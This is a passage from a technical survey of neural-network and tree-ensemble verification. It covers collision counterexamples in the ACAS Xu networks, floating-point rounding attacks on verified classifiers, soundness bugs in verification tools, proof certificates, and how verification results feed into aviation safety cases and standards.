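A network is harder to run backwards than a plant, whose motion over one second is linear once the command is known and can be inverted exactly with a matrix. Bak and Tran avoid inverting the network by rounding the state to a grid before it enters the network, so that all states in a grid cell get the same advisory and one execution per cell is enough. Their program cuts the collision states into small star sets. For each set and each possible last advisory, it computes where the aircraft were a second earlier, keeps the cells in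 which the network gives that advisory, and continues from there. If this leads back to the start of an encounter, the program replays the encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the replay is safe, it refines the grid.

The attempt to prove safety for all speeds, with 1,267,200 starting sets, usually produced a real collision in under a minute. Four of the encounters found are below.

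| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | advice to turn comes as soon as the intruder is in range, but they still collide |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | the ownship turns back into the path of an intruder behind it |
| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | a right turn continues through the last seconds |
| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | advice switches from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

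The second encounter is the most troubling because the network's advice caused the collision. Calculation from the initial state shows that the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if the ownship had flown straight on. For the first encounter, Bak and Tran suggest that a longer detection range might help, but range does not seem to be the main problem. A strong left turn for 30 seconds would have kept the ownship more than 4,000 feet from the intruder's track, but the network advised mostly weak right turns. In the fourth, the switch happens just as the angle to the intruder jumps from $-180$ to 180 degrees, a discontinuity in the input with no physical counterpart.

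Three of these encounters take place at equal altitude and so use only the five networks for $\tau = 0$. All five networks satisfy properties 3 and 4, but these properties apply only when the ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more. The aircraft in these encounters fly more slowly, so they never enter the regions that the proofs cover.

Random testing finds some of these failures, but not reliably. At equal altitude, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters, the number of encounters an earlier study had used to estimate the networks' collision risk. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million contained none.

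ACAS Xu can be defended on several grounds. The networks compress an early prototype, so the result is not evidence about later versions. The result also does not show whether the faults come from the networks or from the lookup table they imitate. Designers also judge such a system by how much it lowers the overall risk of collision, and a system can lower that risk while causing a few collisions. The third encounter is marginal, with a final separation of 498.5 feet against a limit of 500.

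The simplified dynamics are a weaker objection. Bak and Tran assume perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions favour the system, so a collision under them is a serious finding. They also weaken the 32-minute proof that no collision occurs if the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. That proof also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods can extend the analysis to continuous time.

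The proof applies to the networks with rounded inputs, not to the originals. A developer could remove this gap by building the rounding into the controller, though this would make its advice slightly worse. The method only needs to run the model, so it would work just as well for a tree ensemble, provided that the state has few enough variables for a grid.

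## What a verification result guarantees about the running program

The proof at the end of the previous section covers ACAS Xu networks whose inputs a program first rounds to a grid. Most other proofs about networks ignore rounding altogether. They treat the network as a function of real numbers, but the deployed program uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after almost every operation. Single precision, a common format for networks, keeps 24 binary digits. The number $2^{24} + 1$ needs 25, so a computer rounds it to $2^{24}$, and

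$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1.$$

In real arithmetic, both results are 1. A network's output therefore depends on the order in which the program adds, and this order differs between software libraries and processor types. A result of "holds" can also be wrong because of a bug in the verifier.

### Rounding errors in networks

Rounding errors are usually small. For a neuron that adds 50 products, the error is at most about $50 \times 2^{-24}$, or three millionths, of the sum of the products' absolute values. If a property holds by a margin larger than the accumulated error, it also holds for the program. But an attacker can search for inputs where the margin is smaller.

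Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to cause a misclassification despite a robustness proof from MIPVerify, a complete verifier that translates the network into a mixed-integer program for Gurobi. They started with an image for which MIPVerify had proved robustness and darkened it until a further change in brightness of less than $10^{-7}$ would have made the proof fail. They then used MIPVerify to find the permitted input that came closest to being misclassified. Finally, they made random changes of up to $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to small patches of this input, keeping those that reduced the remaining margin, until rounding errors changed the classification.

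They tried 32 handwritten digits and 32 small colour photographs on five implementations of the same network, all from the software framework PyTorch.

| Implementation of the convolution layers | Digits: counterexamples, of 32 | Photographs: counterexamples, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
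| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

Counterexamples were found in 82 of 320 cases that MIPVerify had reported as safe. The Winograd algorithm, which uses fewer multiplications but has larger rounding errors, was by far the most vulnerable. Every starting image lay at the very edge of the robust region, so 82 of 320 is not an error rate for ordinary images. The result does show that a "holds" from this verifier is no guarantee against someone who can choose the inputs.

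CROWN's looser bounds happened to protect it from this attack. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the darkened ones, so there was no proof for the attack to contradict. Jia and Rinard then built a network specifically to defeat CROWN. Its last hidden neuron is never active in real arithmetic, but its input comes as close to zero as possible. The score of the first class is this neuron's output, and the score of the second is a constant $10^{-7}$. CROWN correctly proves that the second class always wins in real arithmetic. In all five implementations, however, rounding errors pushed the neuron's output above $10^{-7}$ for some inputs. An attacker could make the scores look less suspicious by multiplying them by ten million.

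Attackers can also exploit the verifier's own calculations. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used rounding errors in a verifier's optimiser to build networks that are less robust than the verifier computes. Verifiers based on bound propagation do not use such an optimiser, and some round lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that their own rounding errors cannot invalidate the bounds.

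A verification result may not hold if the network runs on a different machine from the one the verifier models. For example, a malicious developer can make a neuron compute $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ and have the network swap its classes whenever the result is 0. This happens on machines that use single precision and add from left to right, because $2^{24} + 1$ is rounded to $2^{24}$. In double precision, or with the terms added in an order that avoids this rounding, the result is 1 and the network behaves normally, so tests and proofs for those machines miss the swap.

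Proving robustness for a slightly larger region than necessary accounts for rounding errors only if the extra margin comes from a bound on the error of the particular implementation. Jia and Rinard warn that a margin chosen without such a bound guarantees nothing, because a network can amplify rounding errors by any factor. Deriving the bound requires knowing how the program orders its operations, and a faster convolution algorithm or a chip with lower precision can invalidate it. The developers of PyRAT state in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. They do not say the same for graphics processors, which most of the leading tools use for speed.

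A developer can instead remove the floating-point errors from the program. If all activations are multiples of $s_0$ and all weights are multiples of $s_1$, every exact sum of products is a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. If the floating-point error is less than half this spacing, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. With $s_0 = s_1 = 2^{-6}$, the spacing is about 0.00024, far larger than the typical error. The network then computes the same function on every machine, so a proof about that function applies to all of them. This requires the developer to train a network with coarse values and the verifier to model the rounding of activations between layers.

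### Rounding errors in tree ensembles

Trees have fewer opportunities for error. A test $x \le c$ compares two stored numbers exactly, but rounding may change those numbers before the comparison. If a program stores the threshold 0.1 in double precision and converts a measurement of 0.1 to single precision, the measurement becomes about 0.1000000015 and takes the right branch instead of the left.

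Adding up the trees' outputs does involve rounding, so Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani made VoTE do the same arithmetic as the program it verifies. It uses 32-bit numbers, adds the outputs of all the trees and then divides by the number of trees. They say this reproduces the calculation errors of scikit-learn and CatBoost. Other libraries may use 64-bit numbers or divide each tree's output before adding.

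Suppose all ten trees of a random forest give a class the probability 1. Adding the outputs first gives 10, and dividing by 10 gives exactly 1. Dividing first turns each output into the single-precision number closest to 0.1, and adding ten of these gives 1.00000012. VoTE would correctly prove that scikit-learn's probabilities never exceed 1, but the same forest in a library that divides first would violate this property. The difference can also change a decision. If eight of the ten trees give 1 and the other two give 0, adding first yields the single-precision number closest to 0.8, and dividing first yields the next one above it. An alarm that sounds when the probability exceeds 0.8 would then go off only in the program that divides first.

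VoTE can match the running program exactly because it enumerates equivalence classes. All inputs in a class lead to the same additions of the same numbers, so a single calculation reproduces the rounding for all of them. A neural network, by contrast, adds different numbers for almost every input. VoTE's quick bound on the sums also holds under rounding if it adds the trees in the library's order. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, and no leaf is below its tree's minimum, so the rounded sum of the leaves cannot be below the rounded sum of the minima. The clique method in the section on larger ensembles merges trees in groups, which changes the order of addition, so it needs a small margin for rounding.

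The match must also hold after software updates. For example, a new library version that sums the trees' outputs in parallel could change the order of summation without changing the trained model.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Eight of the 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* gave at least one answer in the regular track that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

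| Tool | Correct answers | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

These numbers count invalid counterexamples and false "holds" answers together. The organisers accepted none of Agate's "violated" answers, which its author blames on a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples. This kind of error does little harm because running the network on the counterexample exposes it. A false "holds" is much more dangerous, and the published counts don't show how many there were.

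They also include only the false proofs that another tool exposed. The organisers usually don't know the correct answer in advance, so they accept "holds" unless some tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, evaluates the network at evenly spread sample points, searches for the largest and smallest outputs with standard optimisers, and returns "holds" if the range it has found contains no violation. This range may be too small, because the search could miss a narrow spike like the one in the first section. SobolBox's developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", but the competition still credited the tool with 204 proofs. Its total score of 450.8 was not far behind that of nnenum, which performs genuine reachability analysis.

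Judging counterexamples is also difficult. For example, the network $f(x) = x$ on the interval $[0, 1]$ never outputs more than 1, so it satisfies a property that treats outputs of 1.00005 or more as unsafe. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when they checked counterexamples, so a tool could submit $x = 1$ as a counterexample and have it accepted, even though another tool had correctly proved the property.

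In 2026, a counterexample's input had to lie inside the permitted region, with no tolerance. The organisers then ran the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. If the output lay in the unsafe region, the counterexample counted and any tool that had answered "holds" lost points. If the output missed the unsafe region by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received full points, but the counterexample did not count against other tools. Both tools in the example would therefore receive points. The rule prevents the tolerance from penalising a correct proof, but it doesn't settle which tool is right in borderline cases. The organisers acknowledge that the reference output also contains rounding errors.

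### Counterexamples hidden on purpose

A better test of soundness uses problems with known answers. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to contain counterexamples that verifiers would probably not find by running the network. They picked random points and placed a counterexample near the edge of the region around each. They trained the network to misclassify each planted counterexample by only a small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else in the region, including attacks from the previous 300 rounds of training. They then discarded every counterexample that a much stronger attack could find, which left 206 across 26 networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classifies correctly.

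A tool has a bug if it reports that a region containing a planted counterexample is robust. When splitting on neurons, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave false proofs for all ten planted counterexamples in two networks with average-pooling layers, which slide a window across an image and average the values inside it. Both tools computed bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, whose calculation treated the window as always moving by its own width. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

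This weakens the usual argument that a result is reliable because two tools agree. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT search in different ways, but they made the same error because they shared the code that caused it. SuperSimple also builds on auto_LiRPA, so its agreement with α,β-CROWN would also be weak evidence.

The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, 19 of them on vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how it interacts with Gurobi but have not found the cause. In that year's competition, Marabou reported a proof for every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark. No other tool could find a counterexample on that benchmark, so comparing the tools' results could not have revealed a false proof.

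Zhou and colleagues mixed in ordinary regions without planted counterexamples so that developers could not assume every answer should be "violated". The 2025 competition lacked this protection because every instance of its SoundnessBench problems had a counterexample, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The 2026 competition also included a benchmark of 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, in much the same way as in the hardness proof in the first section. The organisers plan to explore using such known answers for scoring. Such tests can expose bugs, but passing them does not show that a verifier has none.

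### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also justify each "holds" result with a certificate that a simpler program checks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that verifiers are too complex to be verified themselves, but with certificates only the checker has to be correct.

For a ReLU network, the certificate relies on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities. If $Ax \le b$ has no solution, there are multipliers $w \ge 0$ such that

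$$w^\top A = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad w^\top b < 0.$$

Multiplying each inequality by its entry of $w$ and adding the results gives $0 \le w^\top b$, which is false. Finding $w$ requires solving a linear program, but checking it takes only multiplication and addition.

The earlier branch-and-bound proof that the small network's $y_1$ stays below 0.6 is a complete example. It splits on the third hidden neuron, and the multipliers show that neither case allows a counterexample.

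| Third neuron | Inequalities that a counterexample must satisfy | Multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | $x_1 - x_2 \le -2.1$, $\;-x_1 \le 0$, $\;x_2 \le 2$ | 1, 1, 1 | $0 \le -0.1$ |
| inactive | $2x_1 \le -1.6$, $\;-x_1 \le 0$ | 1, 2 | $0 \le -1.6$ |

The certificate is a tree with one split and two leaves, each holding a list of multipliers. It also needs a lemma that the first hidden neuron is always active, which follows from $2x_1 + 0.5 \ge 0.5$. The checker confirms the lemma and that the two cases cover everything, and adds up the inequalities.

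*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced certificates of this kind for Marabou. If a rounding error leads the verifier to a false "holds", the sum at some leaf does not produce a contradiction, so the check fails and the user gets a warning. The original checker was also a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so some of the doubts about the verifier applied to it too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) therefore reimplements it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and includes a machine-checked proof of Farkas' lemma. An earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), lets users trade reliability for speed by using unverified data structures or accepting parts of a proof without checking them.

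The main obstacle is the size of the proofs. A proof needs a leaf for every case that the verifier closes, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. For Reluplex's 52,080 splits on ACAS Xu property 3, with one eight-byte multiplier per hidden neuron at each leaf, the certificates would occupy about 125 megabytes, not counting lemmas. That is manageable, but the benchmark on which α,β-CROWN examined 142 million subproblems would require tens of millions of leaves. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes this memory use and adds that the verifier may have to switch off optimisations that its certificates cannot yet justify.

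*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes many unnecessary lemmas and multipliers, reducing proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%. Short certificates for every true property are probably impossible, since they would imply that NP equals coNP.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a common certificate format for any solver. The solver may use fast, inexact arithmetic, but it exports its multipliers as fractions, and the checker uses exact arithmetic. This would suit bound propagation, whose lines and slopes also combine inequalities. In 2026, the VNN-COMP organisers still described requiring a certificate for every "holds" result as a longer-term goal.

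Even a perfect checker confirms only that the property holds for the network when it is computed in exact real arithmetic. It guards against bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but not against rounding errors in the deployed network. The certificate for the small network would still be valid if the program that runs it added terms in an order that changed the output.

### Changes to the weights

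Compressing a network for a small device, or running it on faulty hardware, also changes its weights. NNV3's ModelStar covers a whole range of such changes at once. If the input $x$ is fixed and each weight in one layer may change by $\delta_{ij}$, the input to neuron $i$ is

$$z_i = b_i + \sum_j (W_{ij} + \delta_{ij})\,x_j,$$

which is linear in the changes. A star set can therefore represent this layer's possible values exactly, with the changes as its weights $\alpha$. If two layers change, their changes multiply each other, and ModelStar has to over-approximate the result.

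Tumlin and colleagues tested ModelStar on a digit classifier with five hidden layers. They let all weights of a single layer change independently by up to 0.2% of the range of that layer's weights, which is the largest error from rounding them to 8 bits. ModelStar proved that 69 of 100 images are still classified correctly under any such change, while a rival method, Certificated-Robust, proved this for 13.

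This is a large improvement, but it doesn't certify an 8-bit network, because compression normally rounds the weights of every layer and the experiment changed only one layer at a time. The low-precision program may also use fixed-point arithmetic, which rounds intermediate results and can overflow. Tumlin and colleagues acknowledge that ModelStar does not model this. Once a developer has rounded the weights, their values are known, so any verifier can analyse the compressed network directly. ModelStar is more useful when the changes are unknown in advance, as with hardware that drifts or fails.

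ModelStar could also help with floating-point errors. A standard result of numerical analysis is that a rounded sum of $n$ products equals the exact sum for slightly different weights, each changed by at most a fraction of about $n \cdot 2^{-24}$. This holds for every order of addition, though not for shortcuts such as the Winograd algorithm. For a neuron with 1,024 inputs, the change is about 0.006% of each weight, far less than the changes in the experiment. A proof that allowed such changes in all layers at once, including the biases, would therefore cover most ways of running the network. The bounds would have to stay tight enough across several layers, and wide layers already slow ModelStar down considerably.

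### Guarantees for most inputs

NNV3's probabilistic mode uses conformal inference, a statistical method that turns a sample of errors into a bound on future errors. NNV3 trains a simpler model to imitate the network, then draws new inputs from the region and measures how far the network's outputs deviate from the simpler model's. It enlarges the simpler model's reachable set based on these deviations and checks the resulting star set against the unsafe region as usual.

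Tumlin and colleagues used 9,230 samples per property to analyse a small object detector. The resulting set contains the output for at least 99.9% of inputs, with a confidence of at least 99.9%. The confidence is the probability that the samples were representative enough for that coverage to hold. All three properties they tried passed, in about two minutes each.

The number of samples follows from a short calculation. Suppose the method ignores the largest deviation and uses the second largest as its bound. The probability that $m$ samples then give a coverage below 99.9% is

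$$0.999^m + m \cdot 0.001 \cdot 0.999^{m-1},$$

and 9,230 is the smallest $m$ for which this is at most 0.1%. The network's size does not appear in the formula, which is why the method scales so well.

The guarantee applies to new inputs from the same distribution as the samples. If the program draws each pixel's change uniformly from the permitted range, the guarantee covers uniform random noise, but not an attacker or a camera whose noise follows another pattern. Violations can still occur under uniform noise. If a network violates the property on one ten-thousandth of the region, there is a 40% chance that all 9,230 samples miss this part, and a set that leaves it out still has the stated coverage.

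With many inputs, the gap between typical and worst cases becomes very large. The object detector's images have 8,112 values. If a score adds up the changes to all of them, each drawn uniformly from $[-1, 1]$, the sum has a standard deviation of 52 and stays below about 161 in 99.9% of draws. The largest possible sum is 8,112, about 50 times that threshold. An attacker can reach it by raising every value to its limit, which random sampling will practically never do.

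For a controller, even the permitted failure rate may be too high. At 15 decisions per second, one exception in a thousand would mean one about every 67 seconds if the samples were independent. Successive states of a vehicle are not independent, so exceptions could also come in a row. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) notes that the new verifiers with probabilistic guarantees do not yet provide checkable certificates either.

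Quantitative verification, as in the tool StarV, also uses a probability distribution over the inputs but finds violations without sampling. StarV computes star sets for the network and attaches a distribution, such as a truncated Gaussian, to their weights $\alpha$. Because exact stars record which inputs violate the property, the tool can then calculate how probable those inputs are. It can skip pieces of the region that are too improbable to be worth analysing and add their total probability to the upper bound on the probability of a violation.

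For the small network with $y_1 \ge 0.25$ as the unsafe region, a uniformly distributed input has a probability of exactly 1/128, or about 0.8%, of falling in the triangle of violating inputs. The probability would be much higher if the real inputs clustered near the corner $(0, 2)$, and it could be zero if they never fell in the triangle. The triangle does not depend on the input distribution, so an engineer who later learns more about the inputs only has to recalculate the probability.

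## Using verified input-output mappings in a safety argument

Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of a large aircraft's systems to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years. Engineers therefore combine tests with analysis in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani propose using verification results in such arguments. If engineers can trace a safety requirement to a property of a model's inputs and outputs, a proof of that property becomes evidence for safety.

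The argument has five premises, shown here for property 3 of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance prototype.

| Premise | Example |
|---|---|
| Meeting the requirement controls the hazard | if the system never advises "clear of conflict" with an intruder close ahead, the aircraft will not collide |
| The property captures the requirement | in the input region of property 3, "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score |
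| The property holds for the model | a verifier proves it for 42 networks |
| The deployed component behaves like the model | the avionics software scales the inputs correctly and picks the lowest score |
| Operation stays inside the verified region | the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, nearly head-on, and both aircraft are fast |

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 5%. A better verifier reduces only the chance that the proof is wrong.

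### From hazards to requirements

The first premise fails for ACAS Xu because its ten requirements, though sensible, do not together rule out collisions. Bak and Tran found collisions at speeds that properties 3 and 4 do not cover.

Collins Aerospace met a similar problem with a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports that the verifier Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turns away, as expected, from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But the analysis showed that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A team that had specified only the first requirement would have had a valid proof but missed this fault.

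Researchers often verify robustness to noise and plausibility of range, meaning that outputs stay within stated limits. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani warn that these two properties are generally not enough for safety. For example, a collision predictor that always answers "no collision" with probability 1 satisfies both.

### Robustness cannot hold everywhere

The VoTE paper defines robustness as $f(x) = f(x + \delta)$ for every input $x$ and every change $\delta$ smaller than $\epsilon$ in each coordinate. Only a constant function satisfies this definition as written. For example, if inputs are scaled to $[0, 1]$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, any input can be changed into any other in 21 steps, each smaller than $\epsilon$ in every coordinate. Because no step may change the output, the output must be the same for all inputs.

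A useful classifier must change its answer somewhere, so verifiers check robustness only around chosen points. Those points must lie farther than $\epsilon$ from the true boundary between classes, where vehicles begin to collide. If the distance were measured from the model's own boundary instead, the property would hold by definition and give no information. A simulator can locate the true boundary for two vehicles on known paths, but nobody has an equivalent for photographs.

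Checks around chosen points also cover very little of the input space. In the vehicle study, each test region spans a tenth of the range of four inputs and a twentieth of the range of the other two, so all 3,000 regions together fill at most 0.08% of the space. Whether the result extends to the rest is a statistical question that depends on how well the samples represent real traffic. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani themselves doubt that a safety case can rely on random sampling unless someone establishes mathematically how the samples relate to the required safety property.

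### Images without a specification

For ACAS Xu, a few limits on distance, angle and speed describe "an intruder close ahead", but no comparable formula describes "all images of a pedestrian". If engineers could write one, they could use it as the detector instead of a network.

One substitute is to let a second network generate the images. Let $G(s, z)$ be an image of a vehicle at distance $s$, where $z$ stands for lighting and other conditions, and let $h$ be the network that estimates the distance. The property is then

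$$|h(G(s, z)) - s| \le t \quad \text{for all } s \in S,\ z \in Z,$$

with $t$ as the permitted error. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* takes this form. It has only five inputs, one for the distance and four for the conditions, instead of thousands of pixels. The best tools proved 8 of its 21 properties and refuted 12.

Even a proof covers only images the generator can produce. If the generator's training data contained no low sun or wet roads, its images may not contain them either. In this benchmark, the estimator also helped train the generator, so both may handle the same conditions poorly. An engineer could allow each pixel to differ from the generated image by up to a set margin, but would then need evidence that real images stay within it.

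Another benchmark computes its images from a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room instead of using a learned generator. The best tools proved in 93 of 100 cases that an object classifier's output stays the same when the camera moves slightly. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, and a robot's camera moves much farther between two frames. The specification is realistic in form, but the verified region is far too small for a safety argument about a moving robot.

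### The bearing networks

Collins Aerospace also supplied the most thoroughly documented industrial example, a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical component such as a bearing will last. Its inputs are sensor measurements over a window of time. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, turned the requirements into properties for network verifiers. The competition uses three versions of the network, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs, and three types of property:

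- Robustness properties change 2 to 16 of the inputs by 5% to 40% and limit the effect on the estimate.
- Monotonicity properties shift measurements by 5% to 20% in one direction. Roughly, signs of faster wear must not lengthen the estimated life.
- If-then properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

Seven tools decided all 62 instances in 2026, proving 45 and refuting 17. The verification problem is therefore solved for these networks and properties, but proving the properties does not establish that the requirement is met. Each robustness region fixes at least 384 measurements at the exact values from one test recording. A new bearing will practically never reproduce those values, so its data will almost certainly lie outside every region that the robustness proofs cover.

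In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) explicitly replace each global property with local ones at the points of the test set. They leave bounds on the resulting error to future work. Until such bounds exist, the local proofs are better evidence than ordinary tests at the same points, but they do not prove the global requirement.

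Part of the difficulty used to be the file format. Global monotonicity compares two inputs, as in

$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \ge f(x'),$$

where larger measurements mean more wear. A verifier has to analyse two copies of the network at once, which the competition's old format could not express directly. Version 2.0, released in 2026, can. The problem then has 800 to 1,600 inputs, so being able to write the property down does not make it provable.

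The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied the same application with Collins. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, which summarises their joint report of April 2023, formal methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of the agency's certification objectives. The report recommends no particular tool and concludes that the tools need to scale better. The study is good evidence that formal methods can contribute to certification. It does not show that they are sufficient for a network that steers an aircraft, because the network studied supports maintenance on the ground, where other inspections can catch a mistake.

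### What aviation standards ask of a proof

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Developers must trace the code to requirements and show that their tests exercise its structure. Cofer explains why neither works for a neural network. No single weight implements a requirement, and a few tests can reach all of the code because the same multiplications and additions run for every input. Full coverage therefore does not reveal unintended behaviour.

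DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C from 2011, allows developers to use formal analysis as evidence. It makes three basic demands:

- The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning.
- The developer must justify that the method is sound, so that it never reports a property as true when it may be false.
- The developer must describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis.

Sampling-based results do not qualify as formal proofs, however high their stated confidence, because they are not sound. The requirement about assumptions covers the real-number arithmetic that most network verifiers use, which differs from the arithmetic on the aircraft. A proof does not replace all testing, because DO-333 still requires tests on the target computer. Collins Aerospace (2019) told its engineers to expect formal methods to eliminate "some, but not all" testing.

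The verifier may also need approval, known as tool qualification. It can fail to detect an error in the flight software, but it cannot insert one. Under DO-178C, such a tool normally needs the lowest of five qualification levels, TQL-5. For software at levels A and B, it needs TQL-4 if the developer also uses its results to justify skipping other verification or development work. DO-330 describes the evidence for each level. For TQL-5, the user specifies what the tool must do and shows that it does this in the environment where it will run. TQL-4 adds evidence about the tool's own requirements and development.

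These demands are lighter than those for a compiler, which can insert errors, but they would still be hard to meet for a research tool that changes every few months and depends on graphics libraries and a commercial optimiser. Proof certificates would help, because a developer could qualify the small checker instead of the verifier. VoTE's simplicity would also help. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani attribute much of the difficulty of qualifying verification tools to the expressive programming languages those tools must analyse, whereas a tree ensemble needs only comparisons and additions.

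### The component in operation

A proof about a model does not cover the code around it or the data it receives. ACAS Xu chooses the advice with the lowest score. If a programmer mistakenly selected the highest, the system would give the worst-rated advice even though every proof about the scores remained valid. Converting a speed from the wrong unit could also lead to bad advice without invalidating the proofs. An engineer can close this gap by verifying the whole chain from sensor reading to command and accounting for the rounding differences discussed in the previous section.

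Keeping operation inside the verified region is easiest when there are few inputs. With five inputs, a monitor needs only ten comparisons to check each one against its lower and upper bounds, and a separate program can take over if any check fails. However, the monitor checks measurements, not the true state. If a sensor reports a distance of 1,700 feet, which is inside the region, when the true distance is 1,400 feet, which is outside it, the monitor will accept the reading. The proof therefore has to cover every true state that could produce an accepted measurement, which means extending the region by the sensor's maximum error.

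Range checks are almost useless for images, because random noise also consists of permitted pixel values. Engineers can train a detector for inputs that differ from the training data, but the detector is another statistical component, so the safety argument has to account for its missed detections.

Run-time assurance reduces the reliance on the network. Cofer describes a collision-avoidance demonstration in which a neural network and a conventional backup each proposed a flight plan. A separate program predicted where each plan would take the aircraft and where the intruder would go, and switched to the backup when necessary. The team also tested this setup with a deliberately defective network. If the prediction program and the backup are correct and the switch always comes in time, the network's errors can't cause a collision. The difficult part is then proving that the switch always comes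 in time, which is much like the proofs about control envelopes in the section on safety for all time. Verifying the network still helps, because there would be no point in having one if the system often switched to the backup.

### The rules in late 2026

Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe has been writing a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, to be published as ARP6983 and ED-324. In Cofer's 2023 outline of the draft, developers first define the operating conditions and show that the data represent them. They then verify the trained model, implement it by conventional methods, and show that the implementation on the target hardware preserves the model's properties. These steps largely match the premises above.

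However, Cofer's outline uses different terms from the verification literature. It uses "stability" to mean that small changes to an input have small effects, which verification researchers call local robustness. It uses "robustness" to refer to inputs near the edge of the permitted operating conditions. A certificate of local robustness could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the outline's robustness objective is met, when it actually supports the stability objective.

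The standard, ED-324, is late. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment on 1 August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's official page, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, example applications and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027. The delay for reinforcement learning matters here because many of the controllers in the closed-loop literature are trained with it.

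EASA has moved from guidance towards rules. It published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). On 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025), it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The specifications form a general framework, and Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply it to particular areas of aviation. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards such requirements. The US Federal Aviation Administration instead learns from individual applications before it sets general standards.

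A developer in December 2026 therefore has no finished standard to follow for learned components. Cofer suggested starting with two kinds of software. The first has little effect on safety, and developers could test it without examining its internals. The second consists of small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, which might qualify even for level A if formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing rule out unintended behaviour. This second category includes ACAS Xu but not a vision system for landing.

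### Choosing a model because it can be verified

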